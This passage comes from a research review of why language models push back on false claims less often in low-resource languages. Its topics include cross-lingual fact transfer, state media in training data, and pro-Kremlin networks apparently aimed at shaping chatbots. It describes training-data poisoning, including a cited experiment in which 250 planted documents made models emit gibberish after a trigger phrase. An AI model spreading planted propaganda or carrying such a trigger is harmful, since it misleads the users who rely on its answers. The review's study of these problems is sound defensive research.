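The models' written reasoning gave some support to this idea. The two Qwen models pushed back almost as often when a student or professor wanted resources as when the user asked them to check a claim. The word "wait" appeared in over 95% of their written reasoning, compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only a correlation, since the Qwen models differ from the others in many ways. Adding the phrase tests the idea more directly.

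The team tested the method on 500 prompts per model and language, using both the English phrase and a translation into the prompt's language. Both versions could increase pushback against false statements. With the phrase, some models pushed back in English as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. The phrase also reduced praise, confirmation and hedging, though it didn't always remove them.

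Some of these gains came with false positives, in which models pushed back on true statements. About 13% of the questions in the conversations that Wang and colleagues read had a false premise. At that rate, a 1-percentage-point rise in false positives adds as many mistaken objections as a 6.7-point rise in pushback adds valid ones. A student who is wrongly corrected may also stop believing a fact they had learned correctly.

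The team measured how the phrase changed the replies but didn't test whether readers became better at recognising the errors. Ordinary users usually can't choose the first words of a chatbot's reply. They can more easily ask "Is this true?" before asking for resources. Models refuted the same false statements more explicitly when users asked for a check, but asking only helps people who already suspect something is wrong.

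## Is too little training text the cause?

Too little training text probably explains much of the gap in languages such as Yoruba and Basque, but often indirectly. Models have usually learned the relevant facts from English but have trouble using them in a language they have seen little of. A shortage of text can't explain the poor results in Russian and Chinese, which have plenty.

### Missing, unreachable and misread knowledge

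A model trained on little Yoruba text could fail to correct the myth about antibiotics and flu for several reasons. It may never have learned, in any language, that antibiotics don't affect viruses. It may have learned this from English pages but fail to retrieve it when the question is in Yoruba. Or it may misunderstand the question. Researchers can separate these failures by also asking the question in English, and by asking it in Yoruba together with a text that contains the answer.

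| Failure | Asked in English | Asked in Yoruba | Asked in Yoruba, with the answer in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Unreachable knowledge | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Misread question | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of knowledge that a model seems to have but fails to retrieve in some languages. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

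For famous myths, missing knowledge is the least likely explanation, because a model that corrects a myth in English must have learned the truth somewhere. Missing facts are also rare in the newest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a test of 13 models, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its questions. Both models still often failed to recall these facts, especially obscure ones, though reasoning before answering helped them recall some.

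### Do facts carry over between languages?

For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They then translated each question into the other 11 languages. A model that names Meister in German but not in Hindi has probably learned the fact but failed to transfer it to Hindi.

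Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in both the original language and the language of the question 41.6% of the time. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in the language of the question 65.0% of the time. It therefore answered about 64% of questions correctly in the original language (41.6 ÷ 65.0). It failed on about 36% even in that language, and answered another 22% correctly only in that language. For famous myths, failure to transfer knowledge between languages should account for a larger share of the errors, because Goldman and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are little known outside one language.

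They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Suggesting that it use its knowledge from other languages raised its overall score only from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the right language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. The model scored 94.3% when the prompt included the article itself in its original language. It could read across languages very well, so most of its failures came from retrieval.

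In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of learned facts that carried over to other languages levelled off at about 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The largest models did better overall mainly because they had learned more facts in the original language.

The writing system also matters. Indonesian is unrelated to German or Spanish, but it uses the same alphabet, and facts moved between them easily. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested the effect of script in five newer models that reason before answering, including Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B. In a regression that controlled for the model, the source of the fact and the model's reading ability, a shared script raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, while a shared language family made no significant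 difference.

Reading ability was the strongest predictor in that analysis. Each extra 10 points on a reading test was associated with about 10 more points of accuracy. This fits the idea that too little training text lowers accuracy, since models tend to score worse on reading tests in languages with less training text. But the effect of script is separate from the amount of text, and script can't explain the gaps in Basque and Yoruba, which both use the Latin alphabet.

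Models have trouble across scripts partly because they have to match names written differently. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave three of the models the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on those that didn't. Names matter less for a myth about flu than for a question about an obscure monastery, so script may have a smaller effect on debunked claims.

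### Why do facts fail to carry over?

It is hard to know how often a commercial model saw a fact in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch and inserting 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. The team then fitted this equation to the model's accuracy in language A:

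accuracy = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

Here N_A and N_B are the number of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, and each β is the accuracy gained per appearance. The ratio β_B/β_A compares the value of seeing a fact in B with seeing it in A. If knowledge transferred fully between languages, the ratio would be 100%. In small models, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9%. At 0.9%, a fact would have to appear about 110 times in one language to be worth one appearance in the other.

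Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. The word "flu", for example, would have a different code in each copy. Almost nothing carried over between the copies, even when both contained the same text. Knowledge can therefore become unreachable even when neither copy is short of text and both share the same grammar and subject matter. When the team forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the ratio jumped to 82.7%.

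These models were small and had no post-training. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over far more knowledge between languages in the ECLeKTic test, so the exact ratios probably don't apply to leading chatbots.

The amount of English text matters too. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small English model further on Persian text. In the strictest version of the experiment, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and places in their questions. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian, and facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly carried over at all. The fact that antibiotics don't treat flu appears on many English pages, so it has a better chance of carrying over to Yoruba than the truth about a myth known mainly in Nigeria.

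### Can a model know a fact but give it up easily?

A model may recall a fact in a low-resource language and still abandon it when the prompt contradicts it. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, March 2025) tested this with 50 very easy questions in 17 languages, such as what water turns into in the freezer. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them correctly in English and 84% in Zulu. When the prompt included false answers, such as that the water turns into steam, accuracy fell from about 80% to 40% in Zulu but barely changed in high-resource languages.

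With 50 questions, the margin of error on the lower Zulu score is about 14 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Missing knowledge can't explain it either, because the model had already answered most of the questions correctly in Zulu. The questions are much simpler than real debunked claims, and newer models have replaced both this model and the other one tested, Llama 3.1 8B. But the set-up resembles common situations in which a user states something false or a web search returns an unreliable page.

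New facts were also harder to teach in low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini needed eight passes through 100 invented facts to answer about 80% of the questions correctly in low-resource languages, compared with three in high-resource languages. After training on the facts in English, it answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that models rely more on the text in front of them when they can't recall an answer, which could explain the drop in Zulu. To test this idea, they had four small open models reason through multiple-choice questions, then replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, the replacement affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

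A model's general difficulty with Yoruba could produce the same result, but it should affect every kind of question. Resck and colleagues compared questions that a model had answered in both Yoruba and English. On knowledge questions, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. In mathematics and logic, where recall matters less, the counts were 73 and 40. The evidence is limited because only 35% of the Yoruba replies were usable, and the altered text was the model's own reasoning, not a user's false claim.

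Signs of error inside a model seem to weaken less than its accuracy does when it is tested in Bengali instead of English. In January 2026, Datta and colleagues reported tests of four open models in five languages. They trained a small program, called a detector, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was wrong. The table shows the percentage by which average scores in Bengali fell below those in English.

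| Subject | Fall in the models' accuracy | Fall in the detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64% | 6% |
| Countries | 64% | 2% |
| Official languages | 62% | 1% |
| Science exams | 31% | 18% |
| Humanities exams | 36% | 22% |

The percentages slightly overstate the detector's performance, because a score of 50 is no better than guessing. On capitals, its score fell from 79 to about 74, which is a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Some of the fall in the models' accuracy may also be an artefact of the scoring method. The team checked whether each reply contained the expected spelling, and this check agreed with human judgement less often outside English.

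Even so, the models' internal activity often differed between right and wrong answers in Bengali. A developer might use a detector trained on this difference to make a model admit uncertainty instead of repeating a myth, though the detector would not supply the correction. Datta and colleagues suggest that the detector still works because spotting an error is easier than producing the right answer. Developers would need training examples in each language, since detectors trained only on English lost 25–30% of their score on the factual questions in Bengali.

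### Do models misread the claim or the evidence?

A model that misreads the evidence it is given will fail even if that evidence contains the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a fact-checking article, from which another model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Shah repeated the test after translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

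| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

Llama scored 62 points lower in Romanian than in English. A lack of stored facts can't explain this, because the article supplied the facts.

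However, scores on the test depend on more than reading ability. Fact-checkers had rated 181 of the 190 English claims false and none true, so a model that called everything false would have scored 95%. If Llama answered "not enough evidence" more often in Romanian, that might reflect caution rather than poor comprehension. The claims also differed between languages, and the Romanian ones may have been harder.

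The German figures are particularly doubtful. Shah describes scoring only the claims rated false, but the percentages match counts out of all 190 claims. Llama's German score would then mean 134 correct answers, although only 109 of the German claims were false. The discrepancy matters less for the gap between English and Romanian, because at least 90% of the claims in each language were false.

Larger models have much less trouble reading languages with a fair amount of text. For Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, eight models received two Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. GPT-5.5 and four other large models found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the language of that article. Three models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points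 worse when the question was in English. (When the two articles contradicted each other, answers tended to follow the one in the language of the question, which is a different problem from misreading.)

Strong models may still misread languages with very little training text. In the AfrIFact test, giving GPT-5.2 evidence raised its average score in African languages by only about 2 points, leaving that score far below its English one. If missing facts had caused most of the gap, the evidence should have closed much more of it.

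### Does translating into English help?

If a model reads and recalls better in English, one remedy is to translate the question into English first. In Shah's test, this raised Llama's score by 33 points for the Romanian claims and 39 points for the Greek ones. Qwen's score rose by 8 and 4 points, respectively. These comparisons are fairer than comparisons between languages because the claims stayed the same.

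Translated claims still scored below the English ones. Shah partly blames meaning lost in translation, but the English claims may have been easier. Shah also doesn't say whether the articles were translated, so it is unclear whether the models had been misreading the claims, the articles or both.

Translation can also help when the model has no evidence to read. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the ECLeKTic questions and on facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. The table shows the gains over answering directly, in percentage points.

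| Instruction to the model | Facts in every Wikipedia | Facts in one Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | +7 | +6 |
| Translate into English, answer, translate back | +12 | +9 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +16 | +15 |

More than half of the gain from using English may therefore come from the extra reasoning, with English itself adding perhaps 3 to 5 points. Letting the model choose a language worked better, probably because some facts are easier to retrieve in the language of the place they concern. The same may be true of local myths. The gains on facts found in every Wikipedia edition show that a model can fail to retrieve a fact in a language even when that language's Wikipedia has a page about it.

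In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (September 2026), Mitra and Agrawal compared questions asked in the original language, in English and in both together. Their low-resource languages were Urdu and Yoruba. The reading questions came with a passage containing the answer, while the exam questions required knowledge and reasoning.

| Test and model, low-resource languages | Original language | English | Both |
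|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Qwen3 4B | 46.0% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| Reading, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Exams, Qwen3 4B | 28.6% | 35.9% | 44.6% |
| Exams, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 29.4% | 33.7% |

Qwen's 39-point gain in reading is strong evidence of misreading, because the passage contained everything it needed. Llama's flat result is odd, because the original language should hardly matter once a question and its passage are in English. Yet Llama scored 81.8% on the English versions for high-resource languages and 44.3% on those for Urdu and Yoruba. It could evidently make some use of the English text, since its score rose to 69.7% when a longer prompt told it to reason in the original language, then in English, and then reconcile the two.

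On the exams, both models did best when given both versions of the question. Qwen then scored 45.1% for high-resource languages and 44.6% for Urdu and Yoruba, almost closing its gap. But its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. A chatbot like this might correct more myths while sounding too sure of its remaining mistakes.

Mitra and Agrawal used translations that came with the tests, so a chatbot that had to translate the questions itself would probably gain less. Users can try the remedy by asking a chatbot to translate their question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. These experiments scored only whether answers were right, so they don't show whether translating the answer back makes a correction less plain.

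### How much can the amount of text explain?

The amount of text does not seem to be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the easy questions from Wang, Tang and colleagues did not fall steadily as text became scarcer. Before the team added any false information, GPT-4o-mini scored 92–100% in the ten high-resource languages and 84–88% in the seven low-resource ones. Tamil has about 34 times as much text in Common Crawl as Scottish Gaelic, but the model answered only one more question correctly in Tamil. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B showed a clear difference, scoring 72% in Tamil and 54% in Scottish Gaelic.

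The model matters as well as the language. On TruthfulQA, some models lost nearly three times as many points in Basque as others, although every developer has little Basque text to train on. Some developers may have used more of the available text than others, but they may also have found better ways to make knowledge carry over between languages.

Scarce text does most of its harm when transfer from English is also poor, so no single percentage can describe its contribution. Either reliable transfer or plenty of Yoruba pages about antibiotics could close the gap, which means the same errors could be attributed to scarce text or to poor transfer.

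As a rough judgement, scarce training text probably accounts for most of the gap on old misconceptions in languages like Basque and Yoruba, at least in small models and those from 2024. This includes its effects on how well models read the language and recall facts. In newer models the gap is often smaller, and more of what remains seems to come from problems with reading and retrieval than from missing facts. Scarcity probably explains little or none of the extra false news in models' Russian and Chinese answers.

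## Does it matter what the text in a language says?

The content of training text affects how models describe governments. When researchers further trained a model on news scripted by the Chinese state, its answers about China's government became more favourable. There is much less evidence that such text makes models repeat debunked claims. It could, however, help explain why models repeat more false news in Russian and Chinese, which a shortage of text can't explain.

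### Six studies of state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from web archives to models' answers, then looked for a similar pattern in other countries. They started with about 531,000 newspaper articles that probably followed central government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

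| Study | What the team did | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese web documents for passages shared with these articles | 1.64% matched | Descriptive |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of 1,000 phrases typical of the articles | Models completed between 3% and almost 10% | Descriptive |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on Chinese documents | After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time | Causal |
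| 4 | Asked the same questions about China in Chinese and English | People found the Chinese reply more favourable 75.3% of the time | Causal for language, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeated this with real users' questions | Every model was more favourable in Chinese | Causal for language, not for state media |
| 6 | Compared replies about 37 countries in English and the national language | Replies in the national language were more favourable where the press was less free | Correlational |

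In the first study, the match rate was much higher for pages about politics, reaching 24% for one political keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread elsewhere. The team found 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied passages on any site with pages on a single site. When the team also searched for passages copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12.

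The second study shows that commercial models have probably seen this text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers. Memorization rates were at least as high for this text as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Differences in the test may explain some of the rise, because the team told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer replies.

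Only the third study changed what a model learned. The team trained Llama 2 13B, which had previously been trained on little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 documents of scripted news, other state-controlled news or general web text. All three made its answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the one trained on web text. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. The effect may be weaker in commercial models, because Llama was trained on these documents last, and models tend to retain recent training text better.

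For the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's replies without knowing which language each had come from. On questions that weren't about China, they preferred the Chinese reply no more often than chance. When a model judged the replies, it rated the Chinese one more favourable in 69% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model tested. The team changed only the language, so language caused the difference, but state media are just one possible reason. Chinese text unconnected to the state may also be more favourable to China, as the effect of general web text in the third study suggests.

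The developer's nationality doesn't explain the language effect. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, framing that matched the Chinese state's appeared in 16% of replies to Chinese prompts and 6% of replies to English ones. Every model showed this difference, whatever its origin. Developers still matter. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in both languages.

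The sixth study covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could influence much of the text. The pattern appeared only in questions about the country itself, so a generally more positive tone in some languages is a less likely explanation. But countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of state media. The *Cross-National Audit* on the project's website finds the same relationship in newer models, including GPT-5.5. The audit leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed a third of the prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

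### Does favourable text lead to false answers?

These studies mostly measured favourability, which is different from accuracy. One reply about a dam might emphasise the electricity it produces and another the people who lost their homes, and every sentence in both could be true. Whether China is an autocracy also depends partly on definitions, so it differs from the debunked claims that NewsGuard tests.

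The same mechanism could also improve answers. In a smaller analysis of official vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies can influence models too, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. If a health ministry publishes many accurate pages, a model may answer vaccine questions more accurately in the language of those pages.

The team could test the effect on corrections directly by asking each model from the third study about debunked claims that the scripted articles repeat, debunked claims that the articles don't mention, and similar true claims. If the correction rate fell only for the first group, the text would be the likely cause.

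*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) came closer to measuring how models handle false claims. It compared Google's open model Gemma 3 12B with three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. None of the models could search the web. For each of ten disputes, such as whether Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, each model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Kremlin's. These are the results in Russian, using a prompt that asked for detailed analysis.

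| Model | Adapted for speakers of | Average probability given to the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | (original model) | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

The Russian version, Saiga, did best, and one of the Ukrainian versions, Lapa, did worst. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Saiga gave the factual position 95% and Lapa 30%. Both listed similar facts, but Saiga called the Kremlin's arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate history.

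Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text included Russian journalism that rebuts Kremlin claims. They didn't examine that text, so this is a guess, but Russian-language text does include opposition to the Kremlin as well as support for it. The percentages are also unreliable. With a shorter, more casual prompt, MamayLM's lead over the average of the four models disappeared. In one response, Gemma described the evidence for the factual position as much stronger, then gave that position 35%.

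### How much of the web is state media?

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, released in October 2026, describes 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. The researchers found them by searching the FineWeb collections for websites listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much governments control each outlet. The last column below multiplies the state media share by the proportion of state media pages that came from controlled outlets.

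| Language | Pages from state media | Pages from outlets rated as state-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | under 0.2% |

The Uyghur and Belarusian figures in the last column are minimums, because some outlets have no rating. Nynorsk and Uyghur both have a lot of state media, but the Nynorsk pages come from editorially independent outlets.

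The Chinese share is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The dataset includes only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted matching passages on any site. The figures for other languages may therefore also understate how far state media text has spread.

Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, the programs that copy pages for archives. State media make up only about 0.2% of all English pages, so their influence is likely to be greatest on subjects that few other sites cover.

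### How does a false claim get from a website into an answer?

One way a web page can influence a model's answers is through training data. If a crawler copies the page into an archive and the page passes the developer's filters, training on it makes the model slightly more likely to write similar text. The page can then influence answers long after its publisher has deleted it.

A language model doesn't necessarily learn the propaganda that is published online. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for propaganda in the web archive Common Crawl and in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The archive had copied an article about US "biolabs" in Ukraine from the Russian state outlet RT at least 17 times in 2023. When the researchers gave Llama the opening sentence, it wrote the rest almost word for word. But they couldn't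 get it to reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, a covert Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. The archive saved most pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, without the article text, because its crawler doesn't run the code that displays it.

The researchers used a version of Llama without post-training, which only continues text, so its ability to recite the RT article doesn't mean that a chatbot would endorse it. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger phrase. That result is a poor guide to how many articles it would take to change an answer about biolabs.

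Developers can remove propaganda before training, but blocking websites catches only part of it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers blocked sites under EU sanctions in every language and also filtered Russian text by topic. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of known propaganda sites and found that it identified only 35% of the pages that supported pro-Kremlin narratives. Most of the pages it missed were on mainstream news, government and similar sites.

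The other path is retrieval. The chatbot decides whether to search and, if it does, writes a query, chooses which of the returned pages to use and writes a reply. A false page can therefore affect an answer on the day it appears, and can stop doing so as soon as the search engine removes it or better pages outrank it.

Search results differ by language. Tonneau and colleagues entered the same 40 queries about Russia, Ukraine and the West into four search engines in nine languages, then had people read a sample of the results. In Russian, 36% of the sampled pages supported a pro-Kremlin narrative, compared with 20% in English, 15% in Ukrainian and 8% in Hindi. About half of the results came from queries that already used the Kremlin's framing. Some of the narratives are opinions, such as that the US seeks global dominance, and the searches date from January 2024, so these figures don't measure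 how often today's chatbots repeat false news. They do suggest that a chatbot would find more propaganda when searching in Russian.

### How a data void forms

Suppose a website invents a secret laboratory in a small Armenian town. Other fringe sites copy the story, including the laboratory's name, while reliable outlets ignore it or never hear of it. Anyone who searches for the name then finds only pages that repeat the claim. Lawfare describes this happening with stories from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, which spread to so many sites that they turn up in ordinary searches. Searches for the name keep returning only those pages until a fact-checker or a reliable news outlet publishes something that search engines can find.

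Languages with few journalists and fact-checkers probably have more voids, and those voids probably last longer. Governments can also create voids by censoring reliable reports. But a void doesn't always contain propaganda. Hindi has far less text than English, yet the Hindi search results contained less support for Kremlin narratives, perhaps because fewer people write pro-Kremlin pages for Hindi readers. When nobody has published a false claim in a language, a search may return nothing relevant or return English pages instead.

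*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests what happens when one country's media dominate the articles given to a model. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, answered questions in several languages about who owns 251 disputed territories. In one version, a question in Russian came only with articles from Russian state media, and a question in Ukrainian only with Ukrainian ones. In another, every question came with articles from all the countries involved. The answers differed more between languages in the first version. They differed most when the articles were in English, the language state media often use for foreign readers.

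The experiment shows that the retrieved articles caused some of the difference, because the models and questions stayed the same. State media articles lowered the models' accuracy in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, but this evidence is weaker because the reference answers came from Wikipedia and who owns a disputed territory is often an open question.

### Which path produced the answer?

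Researchers can often tell the paths apart by asking the same question under different conditions.

| Check | If training data is responsible | If retrieval is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The model still repeats the claim | The model stops repeating it |
| Replace the retrieved pages with reliable ones | The model may still repeat the claim | The model stops repeating it |
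| Use a claim that first appeared after training ended | The model can't have learned it | The model can still find it |

The results won't always be this clear, because a model may have absorbed a claim in training and then retrieve pages that support it, so that both training and retrieval contribute. Links in the reply are useful clues but aren't proof, since chatbots sometimes cite pages that contradict what they have written. When Mistral's Vibe cited Xinhua for the petition against Taiwan's president, retrieval was the likely cause, but NewsGuard would have had to repeat the question without search to confirm it.

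### Planted propaganda or missing sources?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM*, apparently aimed more at AI models than at people. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" described their concerns in March 2025 in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The same month, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

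Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that missing sources are a better explanation. In April 2025, they tested four chatbots with 13 English prompts about Kremlin claims, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They say NewsGuard's higher figure came from obscure prompts and from counting replies that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

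Their main evidence for data voids is the pattern of citations. Of the 34 replies that cited Pravda, 14 answered NewsGuard's prompts and 20 answered prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. If the network had influenced the chatbots more generally, its sites should also have appeared in replies about well-known claims.

Pravda also seems to have caused few of the false answers. Only four of the 21 false replies used its pages to support a false claim, so the other 17 had some other basis. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. These figures suggest that the network mattered less, but they don't show that data voids caused the remaining errors. Some may have come from training data or from the model inventing an answer. The results can't separate these causes because the chatbots decided whether to search, according to the study's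 *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025).

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Riddle, which covers Russian politics, argues that NewsGuard's findings are consistent with those of Alyukov and colleagues because propaganda is most effective on obscure topics. A data void leads to a false answer only if someone has published a false page on the topic. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not other media cover them. But a network that publishes millions of articles on all kinds of topics will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

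For retrieval in English, the lack of good sources probably matters more, since Pravda's pages rarely appeared when better ones existed. The best evidence that training data influences models concerns openly published state media, such as RT and China's scripted news, rather than networks built to deceive models. That could change, because Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, too late to affect the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

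The answer may differ in other languages, where voids are probably more common. Researchers could ask chatbots about the same obscure false claims in English, Armenian and Ukrainian, with search on and off, then repeat the test after a reliable outlet publishes a correction in one of those languages. If the false answers stop only in that language, local fact-checking would help more than blocking Pravda's websites.

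## Is safety training centred on English the cause?

Post-training centred on English probably contributes to the gap, but mainly in languages a model handles poorly. In the Llama models tested on TruthfulQA, the gap between English and Basque grew from almost nothing before post-training to about 26 points afterwards. But the same training seems to have carried over fairly well to Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and Google's Gemma models improved about as much in Basque as in English.

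### How could a model learn to correct people mainly in English?

Suppose post-training teaches a model to point out the mistake when an English-speaking user takes a myth for granted. The model will do the same in Basque only if it treats a Basque question about the fastest antibiotic for flu as a similar case. Otherwise, it may name an antibiotic, as a model without post-training might.

Meta has described its post-training data in unusual detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives these shares for the Llama 3.1 models.

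| Type of data | General English | Multilingual | Code, reasoning and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of good replies | 52.7% | 3.0% | 44.3% |
| Comparisons between replies | 82.0% | 5.2% | 12.8% |

The multilingual examples cover German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Few of them are likely to have taught the model to correct false claims, because about 79% came from translated maths problems or existing language-processing datasets, such as sets of exam questions. Linguists and native speakers supplied only 2.4% of the multilingual examples, which is about 0.07% of all the examples of good replies.

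Meta also avoided translating English examples into other languages, except for maths, because translations can sound unnatural and tend to reflect English-speaking culture. The policy is sensible, but it means any English examples of correcting a myth probably had no direct counterparts in Spanish or Hindi. Some other models, such as Apertus, had a much larger share of multilingual data.

### What do developers disclose about languages?

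Most developers disclose less than Meta did. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety research centred on English and that the imbalance was growing. It also examined 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty of the models support many languages, but only five of the reports describe both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages. Some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), from the developer Cohere, acknowledges that models are still much less capable and less safe outside a few dominant languages.

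More recent disclosures cover harmful requests better than corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It combines the results for all seven languages into one score. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have scored about 95% in every language, or 97% in six and 81% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language.

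Anthropic doesn't name any languages for the honesty tests in the same document, although it says that "Output quality varies by language." In April 2026, Anthropic listed separate tests of multilingual factual errors and of false premises for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The multilingual test used ECLeKTic's questions about obscure facts in 12 languages, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary. Running the false-premise test in the same 12 languages would come much closer to measuring how corrections differ by language.

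### What did post-training change in Basque?

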